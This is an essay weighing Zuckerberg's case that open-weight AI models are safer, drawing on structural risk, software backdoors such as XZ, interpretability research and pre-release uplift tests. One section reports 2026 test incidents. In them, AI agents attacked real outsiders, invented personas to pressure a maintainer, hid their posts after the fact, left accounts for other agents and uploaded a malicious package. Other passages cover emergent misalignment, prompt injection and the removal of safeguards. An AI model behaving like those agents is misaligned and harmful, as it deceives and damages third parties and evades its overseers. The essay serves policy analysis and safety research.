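
### When everyone follows their incentives

The hardest case for the division is harm that no one intends, caused by AI systems that do what their owners want. For example, a dozen freight companies might compete on price. If one lets an AI system set its rates, choose its suppliers and decide whom to hire, because the system is faster and cheaper than managers, the others have to do the same or lose their customers. A company that insists on having people review each decision fails. After some years, no one at any of the companies understands how it operates, and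 none could take the decisions back and stay in business. If the same thing happened in banks, power companies and armies, people could lose control of much that they depend on without anyone having chosen it.

Mowshowitz's main objection is that Zuckerberg treats every unintentional harm as somebody's mistake. He accepts that the distinction between intentional and unintentional harm is often useful, and "in some sense axiomatically true", since people either intend a harm or they don't. But he writes, "An unintentional harm can result from everyone following their individual incentives." He has in mind people who compete through their AI systems and feel constant pressure to give those systems more authority and remove humans from decisions. In his view, open models would leave no way to limit this competition short of monitoring every computer.

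Five years before Zuckerberg's letter, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse leaves out structural risk. In an accident, a system behaves in a way that its makers or users did not intend. In misuse, a person uses it for a harmful purpose. Structural risk comes from the way a technology changes people's situation, so that their reasonable choices lead to a bad result. One of their concerns was nuclear deterrence. If AI became very good at finding submarines and missile launchers, a country might fear losing its whole arsenal in a surprise attack. Its leaders would then have a reason to fire early in a crisis, even though the AI worked as intended and nobody wanted a war.

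Misuse corresponds closely to what Zuckerberg calls intentional harm, while accidents and structural harms both fall under unintentional harm. The threefold division is more useful because it sorts harms by how they come about, which suggests how to address them. Engineers can repair a faulty system, and police can pursue a fraudster. The freight companies need a rule that binds all of them, since any company that holds back alone will lose. Finding flaws in their models wouldn't help much, and making the models more reliable might even speed up the handover.

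None of this shows that closed models are better, since the freight companies could rent their AI from OpenAI or Anthropic and have the same problem. But the problem would be easier to control if a few closed companies supplied all the systems, because a government could require those suppliers to build in human review. Once the freight companies had downloaded the weights, officials would have to inspect each freight company.

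Zuckerberg also has a structural argument, which may be his best. He wrote in 2024 that openness would keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and he made this fear central to his August 2026 essay. According to *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026), he warned that most other labs build AI for companies, governments and other institutions. If those labs lead, he wrote, "the balance of power will favor larger institutions over individuals". That could happen even if every model worked perfectly and no one intended harm. The harm would come from the structure of the market, and he proposes to remedy it by spreading the technology widely. This is the strongest structural argument for openness and has to be weighed against the strongest one on the other side, but dividing harm by intent doesn't help with that comparison.

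### Models that attacked outsiders

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies and a government institute reported that models had attacked real people or organizations during tests, though nobody running the tests had wanted them to. These incidents made one of Zuckerberg's futuristic examples much less remote.

The best-documented case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In a hacking exercise, agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran 122 attempts across seven models. It gave the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block help with hacking, to measure the most they could do. On 28 July, its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped the tests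 within an hour.

In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took action against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several people to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. One agent also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

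AISI never told the agents to deceive anyone, but it also didn't tell them to leave outsiders alone, because it wasn't clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. In some runs, AISI also set up the task wrongly, so the agent believed there was no permitted way to finish. This doesn't fully explain the behavior, since agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed.

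AISI first called the evidence mixed on whether Mythos 5 knew that its targets were real, and its researchers then replayed the situation in simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It frequently attacked even in situations where it answered, when the researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

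Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about incidents in its own tests, where an outside partner had mistakenly left internet access open. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a fuller investigation, it also blamed the models for "biased reasoning" about whether the targets were real and for "recklessness" in pursuing the task. When its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model carried on much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

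Meta also disclosed, on 5 August 2026, that one of its models had broken into another company during a security test. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* quotes Meta as saying that Irregular, an outside testing firm, had misconfigured the test and "inadvertently" given the model internet access. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) reports Meta's statement that the model had exploited a security flaw "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies". Zuckerberg published his new essay five days later. Chan and Ortutay report that Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, responded by citing the incidents and asking what made Meta think that anyone could control something far more capable.

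All of this is unintentional harm, or an attempt at it, under Zuckerberg's definition, because only the intent of "those running" the system counts. AISI's staff wanted the models to break into a simulated network and nothing else. To the maintainer, though, the attack looked like a criminal's, with false names and a cover-up. He also stopped it as he would have stopped a criminal, by reading the code and rejecting it. Defenses against bad actors therefore also matter for unintentional harm, which Zuckerberg's scheme gives no reason to expect.

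The incidents complicate the arguments on both sides of the debate about open weights. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are closed models, and keeping them closed did not prevent the attacks. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehavior this severe. But AISI stresses that it tested the models without their filters, a form the public could not buy. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without filters. Anthropic could also add monitoring and replace the model once it understood the problem. In Anthropic's simulations of a task with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. A developer that had published the weights could also release a better successor, but people could keep using the old model.

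These were all hacking tests, in which people had told a model to attack something. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use. The incidents show that capable agents can behave this way, but they are weak evidence of how often a hobbyist's agent would.

### What a defender can answer

A defender of the letter can fairly say that the two categories still work, because every case above fits one or the other once it is clear whether knowingly taking a risk counts as intent. Zuckerberg was writing a short letter for developers and politicians, who needed a simple scheme, and he named self-replicating models and runaway goals two years before AISI's agents started leaving accounts for each other. The division also separates whether a model does what its user wants from whether the user wants something terrible, two questions that people often confuse.

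The defender can add that the letter compares open models with closed ones, so a critic needs more than a harm that openness fails to prevent if closed models would cause it too. The freight companies are an example of this, and AISI's test is partly one.

That reply works well against anyone who thinks closing the weights would solve these problems. It gives less support to Zuckerberg's own claim that open models are "significantly safer" against unintentional harm as a whole. To defend that claim, he needs public examination to reduce harm from an agent that invents reasons for attacking strangers, as well as from a chatbot that gets a dose wrong.

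## Whether public scrutiny makes open models safer

Zuckerberg argues in only a few sentences that openness should prevent accidents because open models, like open-source software, "can be widely scrutinized".

For public scrutiny to make open models safer, as Zuckerberg argues it does, outsiders must be able to inspect a model, they must find its faults, somebody must fix those faults, and the people who run the model must adopt the fixes. If any of these steps fails, the fault remains, however many people looked for it.

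### Two backdoors in open software

In 1999 the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He called this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who created Linux. The evidence for it is mixed. The software engineer Robert Glass called it a fallacy, because research suggested that reviewers beyond the first two to four find few additional bugs. But in 2020 Idan Amit and Dror Feitelson compared popular and unpopular projects from the same organizations, and found that Google's popular projects fixed bugs at a 27 percent higher rate.

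The database program InterBase is a good example in favor of openness. Its maker, Borland, built in an account with the user name "politically" and the password "correct" so the program could access its own list of passwords. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Borland/Inprise Interbase SQL database server contains backdoor superuser account with known password* (2001), anyone who could reach the server over a network could use this account to change anything in the database, and customers had no normal way to delete it. Borland shipped the program with this account for about seven years. It opened the source code in July 2000, a German developer found the account within six months, and a patch was out by January 2001.

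The security expert Bruce Schneier cautioned in *Back Door Security Threat in Interbase Teaches Broader Lessons* (2001) that the outcome would have been very different if the person who found the back door had wanted to break into systems. Within days of the announcement, people were scanning the internet for servers that still had the back-door account, and he expected many to stay vulnerable for years.

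The case against relying on public scrutiny comes from an attack on XZ Utils, a free compression program found in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to it for over two years, while accounts that were probably fake pressed the maintainer to share control. In February 2024 Jia Tan added a backdoor that would have let whoever held a secret key take over computers through SSH, the standard remote login program. The computer scientist Alex Stamos said it could have been "the most widespread and effective backdoor ever planted".

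Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor in XZ after noticing that failed logins on a test version of Linux took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to XZ and reported it in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). Nobody had caught the backdoor by reading the code. Most of the malicious code was public but disguised as test files, and the instruction that activated it appeared only in the packaged releases, so a volunteer who read the public source code would have missed that instruction.

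Openness still helped once Freund was suspicious, because he could trace the problem into the source code. Linux distributors went back to older versions within hours, and few ordinary users had installed the compromised ones. But the attacker had also gained access because the project was open to volunteers, and the discovery depended on one person's curiosity about a half-second delay.

### When openness cancels out

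Access to source code helps attackers find vulnerabilities as well as helping defenders fix them. In his 2002 paper *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson showed that, under the standard assumptions of reliability theory, it helps both equally.

He imagines a program with many bugs, some easy to hit and others very rare. Testers find the easy ones early, so each further hour of testing does less good. A bug that turns up at rate Eᵢ has a probability of e^(−Eᵢt) of staying hidden through t hours of random testing. Adding up what the surviving bugs contribute, Anderson gets a simple approximation for E, the rate at which the program still fails:

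E ≈ K/t

K depends on how good the code was to begin with. If K is 1, a program needs 10,000 hours of testing before it will run for 10,000 hours between failures.

Now suppose that closing the code makes bugs λ times harder to find. If only attackers lose access, they hit bugs λ times less often, and the failure rate they see drops to K/λt. If the defenders lose access too, t hours of their testing do only as much good as t/λ hours did before. That multiplies the failure rate by λ, and the two effects cancel. In a later chapter, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. With λ at 5, K at 1 and 10,000 hours of testing, the results are:

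| Who can read the code | Testing is worth | Attacker's average time to find a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Nobody | 2,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Defenders only | 10,000 hours | 50,000 hours |
| Attackers only | 2,000 hours | 2,000 hours |

A company that keeps its code secret wants its own staff to be able to read it while attackers can't. Anderson thought this advantage would fade, because tens of thousands of outside users soon do far more testing without the code than a few dozen insiders do with it. If a thief steals the code and shares it with other attackers, the company is worse off than if it had published the code itself.

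The result assumes that the bugs are numerous and independent, that people find them at random, and that someone fixes each one immediately. Anderson didn't believe real systems meet these conditions, and he wanted people to debate the exceptions.

One exception is a system with a huge number of very rare bugs. In his example, a million bugs each take a billion hours to find, but an attacker will find one of them after about a thousand hours. A defender who searches for a million hours will remove about a thousand bugs, so there is a 99.9 percent chance that the attacker's bug is still there. A language model accepts any text as input, so its faults are probably more like these than like those of a small program.

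Slow repairs also help attackers, and AI is making it harder for maintainers to keep up. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes how Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic asked the company's programming agent to find vulnerabilities in the Linux source code. It found several that attackers could exploit over a network, including one that people had missed for 23 years. In Project Glasswing, which began in spring 2026, Anthropic set out to scan thousands of open-source projects with a stronger model. By 22 May it had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of fixes for 97 of them, about 6 percent.

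Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches odd and complained that Anthropic would not release the details. Timing may be part of the explanation, since the convention is to give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw. Volunteers are also struggling with the volume of reports. Torvalds called the Linux security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" that month because of AI-written reports, according to *AI Bug Reports*. One maker of scheduling software has closed its source code, fearing that AI would find flaws faster than the company could protect its customers.

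Anderson's symmetry is a weaker objection to Zuckerberg's argument than it first appears, because it concerns security, where one side is searching for flaws to exploit. Zuckerberg applies the argument to unintentional harm, and nobody is looking for the question that makes a chatbot get a child's painkiller dose wrong. Parents will come across it at the same rate whether or not the weights are public, so anything that helps testers find it sooner is a gain. Open and closed models are still closely matched here, because a closed company can see its customers' conversations, which serve as a vast number of tests that the publisher of an open model lacks.

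### Looking inside a model

The developer who found the InterBase account could read the password in the source code. Nobody can read a model's rule about painkillers that way, because the model's weights are numbers and the rule isn't written out in any of them. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, thinks open source works well for operating systems but that people can't scrutinize AI models in the same way, according to the journalism magazine CJR.

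Llama is also harder to scrutinize than Linux because Meta keeps the model's training data private. Someone who finds an unwanted behavior in Llama can't check whether it came from that data, while a programmer who finds a bug in Linux can look up who wrote the line and when.

Researchers who have a model's weights can study it in ways that a closed model's customers can't. They can record the numbers the model computes as it processes a text, change those numbers, and see how the answer changes. They can also retrain the model on anything they like, and no company can cut them off for asking alarming questions. Several findings from 2025 and 2026 relied on this access.

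One line of work began when Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o, a closed model, on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about a fifth of the time. The researchers could not look inside GPT-4o to find out why.

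In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40 percent of the models' answers to unrelated questions were malicious, and a tiny add-on to a single layer of a 14-billion-parameter model was enough to cause the effect. In a companion paper, the group isolated a pattern of internal activity that accompanied the bad behavior in one model. Blocking that pattern also suppressed the behavior in models fine-tuned on different data.

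This bears on Zuckerberg's example of bad health advice. A company that fine-tunes Llama on careless medical answers may end up with a model that gives malicious answers on other topics, and this work lets the company test for that. OpenAI's researchers studied the effect inside GPT-4o and found that a few hundred good examples were enough to undo it. So a closed company can do such research on its own models, but outsiders can't repeat it on those models.

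In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Christina Lu and colleagues studied why chatbots sometimes slip out of their helpful role. They had three open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 characters and recorded the models' internal activity for each. The characters differed mainly in how much they resembled the models' usual assistant. Long conversations about a user's emotional troubles, or about the nature of AI, pushed the models away from that role, and some then encouraged a simulated user's delusions. Keeping the internal activity within its normal range roughly halved harmful answers to prompts designed to change a model's character, with little loss of ability. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which keeps its own models closed.

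In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote insecure code more often when a request mentioned Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model on its own machines so that filters on DeepSeek's service would not interfere. The model's code had security holes 19 percent of the time when the request contained no politically sensitive words, and 27.2 percent of the time when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike could only guess at the cause because it did not have the training data.

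These studies are good evidence that outsiders can find faults in open models, including some that the developer didn't report. The methods could also help investigate the agents that attacked strangers in the tests of summer 2026. AISI judged Mythos 5's excuses from what the model wrote, while someone with the weights could look inside the model for signs of whether it believed them. But most of the laboratory work used models much smaller than the best closed ones, and nobody has shown that outside research has made open models as a group safer to use than closed ones.

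### Getting a fix to the copies

Farrugia-Roberts accepts that scrutiny does some good. If someone notices a model misbehaving, he writes, developers can correct it by fine-tuning it or changing its instructions, and share the correction with others who use the same model. He doubts they can repair a fault from the main stage of training, which only Meta can repeat.

Even a good fix may not reach everyone who uses an open model. When Anthropic added its new filter to Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, every customer got it as soon as the service returned. Meta can post a corrected Llama on its website, but it cannot replace copies people have already downloaded. Linux software has a milder form of this problem, because distributors routinely send out updates. But in August 2025, more than a year after Freund's warning, the security company Binarly found at least 35 ready-made Linux packages online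 that still contained the XZ backdoor.

Hosting companies do part of the work of updating open models, and a few of them could give most users a corrected version within days. Some developers would resist, because Zuckerberg had promised them a model that nobody could change without their consent. A developer who has tested a product on one version has good reason to keep that version, but the product then keeps the version's faults.

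Publishing a flaw can do harm if people don't fix it. Anderson's chapter discusses the security researcher Eric Rescorla's argument that when software has very many unrelated flaws, fixing one makes it hardly any harder to attack, while announcing the flaw makes every copy without the fix easy to attack. Downloaded models fit this description well when a bad actor can use the flaw.

Some users also don't want the fix, which Mowshowitz considers the main difference from Linux. Linux users want their machines to be secure, which also benefits everyone else. But someone running a language model may want it to write fraudulent messages, or may just find its safeguards annoying, and people can remove those safeguards cheaply. Research on the inner workings of models can help them do this, since a method that locates harmful behavior in a model can also locate its refusal behavior. Mowshowitz still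 counts scrutiny as an advantage overall, but faults Zuckerberg for treating it as the only consideration.

His objection is weaker for the accidents that Zuckerberg had in mind. A hospital that uses Llama to summarize patient records wants the doses to be right and will gladly accept a correction. Hospitals, banks and schools have much the same incentives as Linux users. The companionship company that removes safeguards to please its customers has no such incentive to accept corrections, and publishing the problem will change its behavior only if customers or courts punish it.

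### Llama Guard

Zuckerberg adds that Llama, used with safety systems such as Llama Guard, "will likely be safer and more secure than closed models". Meta's evidence for this was thin. In its technical paper on Llama 3, Meta reported that screening both questions and answers with Llama Guard 3 cut rule-breaking answers in English by 86 percent but roughly doubled needless refusals. Based on internal tests, it also judged Llama 405B with Llama Guard to be at least as safe as competing systems, which it did not name.

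Mowshowitz could not work out what the numbers in that part of the paper meant or how Llama compared with other companies' models, but he picked out some less flattering results. Prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in material given to the model, succeeded 21.7 percent of the time. Under certain prompts, the 405B model ran malicious code in 10.4 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for the 70B model.

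Meta released a second tool, Prompt Guard, to detect prompt injections and attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. Meta said the tool could catch explicitly malicious prompts without further training, but advised developers to train it on data from their own applications for the best results. A large bank can do that, but a small business with one programmer probably won't.

Llama Guard can't by itself make Llama safer than a closed model, because it works on text and a developer can put it in front of GPT-4o as easily as in front of Llama, on top of whatever filters OpenAI already runs. Open weights add the freedom to fit the whole system to one purpose, which could help a careful company a lot. Zuckerberg's claim may well be true of such a company, but it doesn't hold for everyone who runs Llama. Many of them will leave Llama Guard out, while the customers of a closed company get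 its filters whether they want them or not.

### Slow harms and sudden ones

When a model gives a wrong dose, public scrutiny can work easily because somebody can see the mistake, report it and check that it has been fixed. But Zuckerberg's category of unintentional harm also includes the influence of AI on the billions of people who will use it. Farrugia-Roberts argues that such harm may go unnoticed for a long time even with many people watching. A model's answers vary with chance and context, and an effect too small to see in one conversation can add up to a serious problem across a population.

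For example, a model might agree slightly too readily with users who suspect that their friends have turned against them. Each reply would look sympathetic, and the damage would show only if someone compared conversations from thousands of users over months. Access to the weights doesn't provide those conversations. If researchers did find the effect, Farrugia-Roberts adds, they would have trouble tracing it. It could come from Meta's data, other people's fine-tuning or the instructions in a particular app, and most of that is private. A company with a closed model has the conversations and could look for the effect more easily, though it may not want to publish what it finds.

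Public scrutiny is less useful against a sudden loss of control. In many of the scenarios that worry researchers, a model gains a dangerous new ability during training, its developers' tests miss it, and people lose control of the model soon afterwards. By then, Farrugia-Roberts writes, it is too late to file a bug report. He also thinks that wide access makes such an event more likely, since it takes only one reckless developer to push a model too far: "given enough fingers, all catastrophes are shallow." Linux's failures, by contrast, mostly hurt whoever was running it, and people could fix the error and try again.

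A supporter of openness can reply that disasters often have warning signs, such as the incidents of summer 2026. The public learned of those incidents because the companies and AISI chose to report them. Open weights would let outsiders look for such behavior without waiting for anyone to disclose it. But a warning helps only if developers can still hold back the model it concerns.

### The industry letter of July 2026

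Much of the industry has since endorsed a version of this argument. Meta, Google, Amazon, Nvidia, IBM, Palantir and SpaceX signed Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026), as did the Linux Foundation, Mozilla and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. CrowdStrike, which had found the fault in DeepSeek-R1, also signed, and OpenAI joined late. Willison saw the letter as an attempt to prevent US restrictions on open models. Such restrictions were a reasonable worry after the government had forced Fable 5 offline.

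The signers write that open weights let a broad community examine how models behave, find their vulnerabilities, develop safeguards and improve them. They add that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Like Zuckerberg, they cite the record of open-source software.

Zuckerberg wrote that open models should be significantly safer, whereas Microsoft and the other signers say only that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". They concede that developers can't control weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They reply that defenders need capable models too. This addresses the threat from attackers, but they don't explain how a safeguard that researchers develop would reach the copies already in use.

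Some of their requests to governments, such as computing power for researchers and shared datasets and testing tools, would help people find faults. They also want any protections to respond to "real and demonstrated harms". That works when a model writes insecure code or gives a wrong dose, because someone can demonstrate the harm and most users can switch to a better version. But if a model were dangerous from the day of its release, people would already have downloaded it by the time anyone demonstrated the harm.

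## Comparing a model with a search engine, and testing it before release

In a passage on intentional harm that Platformer quoted, Zuckerberg points out that language models learn from text already on the internet, so he first asks whether a model enables more harm than a quick web search does. If a search turns up lock-picking instructions within a minute, a model that repeats them helps a burglar very little.

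The question is sensible, but his reason for asking it is weaker than it looks. A locksmith may have learned everything from public books, but a burglar would still rather bring the locksmith, who can spot the burglar's mistakes and open the door for him. A model trained only on public text could likewise add a great deal to what a search engine provides, so someone has to measure how much.

### What a release adds

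Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Its size depends on which existing tools one counts. Suppose that groups of 100 untrained people each spend a weekend trying to break into a practice copy of a small company's network. The figures in this table are imaginary:

| What the group has | How many get in | What the new open model adds |
|---|---|---|
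| A search engine | 10 | 20 |
| A closed model with its safeguards on | 16 | 14 |
| An earlier open model without safeguards | 27 | 3 |
| The new open model without safeguards | 30 | – |

The new model triples the number of people who get in compared with a search engine. Only three more people get in with it than with the earlier open model, which is too small a difference to distinguish from luck in a test of this size.

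The right comparison depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to publish the new model should look mainly at the difference of three, because the earlier open model is already on people's computers and nobody can recall it. Lawmakers deciding, before any such model is out, whether companies should publish them at all should look at the difference of 14, since people would have the closed models either way. Zuckerberg's comparison with a search engine gives a difference of 20, which includes what closed models have added beyond a search engine, so in this example it is the hardest of the three comparisons for an open model to pass.

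Comparing a new model with earlier open models is the easiest test to pass, but it misses risk that builds up over many releases. If each new model helps three more people succeed than the last one did, no single release looks dangerous, even though ten more releases raise the number who succeed from 30 to 60.

### Two assessments from 2024

Five months before the letter, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way of judging marginal risk. The 25 researchers included Joelle Pineau of Meta. They wanted anyone assessing the misuse of open models to go through six steps:

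1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defenses that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of what open models add.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They then checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They stressed that these studies could still be right, even though they didn't show on their own that open models had made misuse worse.

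Kapoor and colleagues analyzed two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for software that automatically finds security flaws, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use them too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person. This took far less skill than Photoshop, and many of the models ran on a phone. Comparing the model with a search engine would not have revealed this harm, because the images did not exist until the model made them.

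In their verdict on security flaws, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defense. They acknowledged that their method does not weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers nobody has thought of, and they left out scenarios in which AI itself takes over.

On 30 July 2024, a week after the letter, NTIA advised the US government to monitor the risks of open models but not to restrict the weights of those then available. It explained its reasoning in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which drew on 332 public comments. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if open models increased it beyond what was already possible with closed models, other technology such as search engines, and previously published weights. It considered the comparison with published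 weights most relevant to restrictions, because a restriction can do little about weights people can already get.

NTIA concluded that the evidence did not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It found that no model of the time, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than they could get from the internet. That supported Zuckerberg's view of the models he was releasing. But NTIA also warned against using marginal risk as an excuse to publish an unsafe model just because another one exists. It acknowledged a problem with its own advice, since the evidence needed to justify a restriction might appear only after a dangerous model was already out. To get earlier warning, it suggested that the government test the best closed models and measure how long open ones take to catch up.

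### How Meta tested Llama 3.1

An uplift test gives people a task with and without a model and compares how well they do. Meta ran two before releasing Llama 3.1, one on hacking and one on chemical and biological weapons. In both, the people working without the model could use the internet, which is the comparison Zuckerberg's argument requires.

For the hacking test, Meta recruited 62 of its own employees. Half had experience attacking computer systems, and the rest had technical backgrounds but no such experience. Each volunteer spent an hour trying to take over a practice machine with the help of a search engine, then an hour on a second machine of similar difficulty with both a search engine and Llama 3.1 405B. The study's leader checked how many of four phases each person completed, from scanning the network to gaining full control. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* only outlines the test,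 and the details come from *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024).

With Llama, the novices completed 22 percent more phases and took about nine minutes less on each. The experts completed 6 percent fewer, and one of them said "the AI is as bad as I am" at this kind of challenge. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice completed all the phases on either machine.

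Meta accurately reported these results as no significant uplift, but a test this small can easily miss a real effect. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the volunteers' results varied so much that only a large effect would have shown up. If novices really did get 22 percent further, that would matter once thousands of them had the model. The result is also hard to interpret because everyone used Llama in the second hour. The hour of practice beforehand would make Llama look more helpful than it was, but some volunteers may have had to hurry in the second hour because they had meetings.

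The weapons test used teams of two, some with no formal training and others with some training and practical experience in science or operations. Each team had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious chemical or biological attack. The comparison teams had the internet, and the others also had Llama 3 models that could search the web, run code and consult hundreds of scientific papers that Meta had loaded in advance. Specialists scored four stages of each plan, from obtaining the agent to delivering it, for qualities such as scientific accuracy and the chance of success.

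Meta found no significant uplift, either overall or when it analyzed the 70B and 405B models, or chemical and biological attacks, separately. The test was in some ways more demanding than the hacking one, because Meta gave the model useful tools and ran a preliminary study to work out how many teams it needed. However, the paper does not report how many teams took part or their scores, so readers can't judge how large an effect Meta could have missed.

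### Testing the version that attackers will have

People with a model's weights can remove its safeguards for far less than it costs to train a model. Mowshowitz argued that Meta therefore needed to give its testers a version without safeguards. If Llama had refused some of their requests, a finding of no uplift would be little evidence of what an attacker could do with a copy that never refuses. "You must test the thing you are irreversibly causing to exist," he wrote. Even testing a version without safeguards would only partly satisfy him, because attackers can also train the model further or connect it to better software.

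He was still more than 99 percent confident that Llama 3.1 405B was safe enough, because of experience with other models at the level of GPT-4. He thought Meta's tests had added little to that confidence. He worried that Meta would keep publishing stronger models until one was dangerous, and that tests like these would fail to catch it.

The day after the release, Jeffrey Ladish warned that Meta could never undo it. Joshua Saxe, one of the Meta researchers behind *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, replied that he respected the concern and that Meta "showed our work" by publishing its security tests and a paper on the results. Outsiders could check the assessment and run most of the tests themselves.

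The paper answers part of Mowshowitz's objection. The volunteers in the hacking test used a Llama that Wan and colleagues call "unmoderated", and a separate test of fraudulent messages used a version without safety training. But Meta did not fine-tune the model for hacking or give it specialized software. The paper cites work in which such software raised other models' scores on an earlier edition of Meta's tests as much as twentyfold. On chemical and biological weapons, where the stakes are highest, Meta did not say whether the teams' copy of Llama had its safeguards on.

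So Mowshowitz was right that the tests left a gap, though the gap was smaller for hacking than he feared. He was probably also right that it didn't matter for this model. When Meta had Llama 3.1 405B attack a practice Windows machine by itself, every attempt to break in failed.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

A year later, before publishing the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI ran a test much closer to the one Mowshowitz had wanted. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticized the developers of earlier models, including Llama 3, for estimating harm from how often the published version refused unsafe requests, because a determined attacker would change that version. The team therefore trained private copies of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and tested those. They assumed an attacker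 who had technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wanted to know whether attackers could raise the model to the level of danger the company calls High, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

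OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the altered copies did not reach High. On the company's own biology tests, the altered copies beat o3, a closed OpenAI model below High, by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. They were also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, they did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than the Chinese open model DeepSeek-R1 with web access. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, at least one existing open model already matched or nearly matched the unaltered gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the risk. They may have overstated the added risk, because they did not give the rival models the same extra training.

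Asking both questions fixes the flaw in comparing each model only with the last one. A series of models, each slightly more capable than the last, can pass the second question forever, but eventually one will fail the first. This works only if the company refuses to publish that model. In August 2025 that decision was close to becoming a practical one, because OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a newer closed product, as High in biology, and open models were trailing closed ones by months.

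OpenAI's study was also weaker than Meta's tests in one way, because it used written questions and simulated tasks rather than people. It measured what the model knew and could do, but not how much a novice would gain from it. Such tests are quick enough to repeat for every release, which is hard to do with teams of volunteers and expert judges. They are most convincing when a model does badly, since a model that can't answer the questions probably can't help a novice much, but one that answers them all won't necessarily help either.

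### Government tests of open models

In late 2025, open models still seemed to be improving slowly at hacking. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the government, examined Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model Moonshot released that November. CAISI found it only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model, particularly in hacking and mathematics.

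Open models had come much closer to the best closed ones by July 2026, when AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, the strongest open model AISI had tested, matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short hacking tasks. It did less well on a simulated attack on a company network, where it matched a closed model almost seven months older. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

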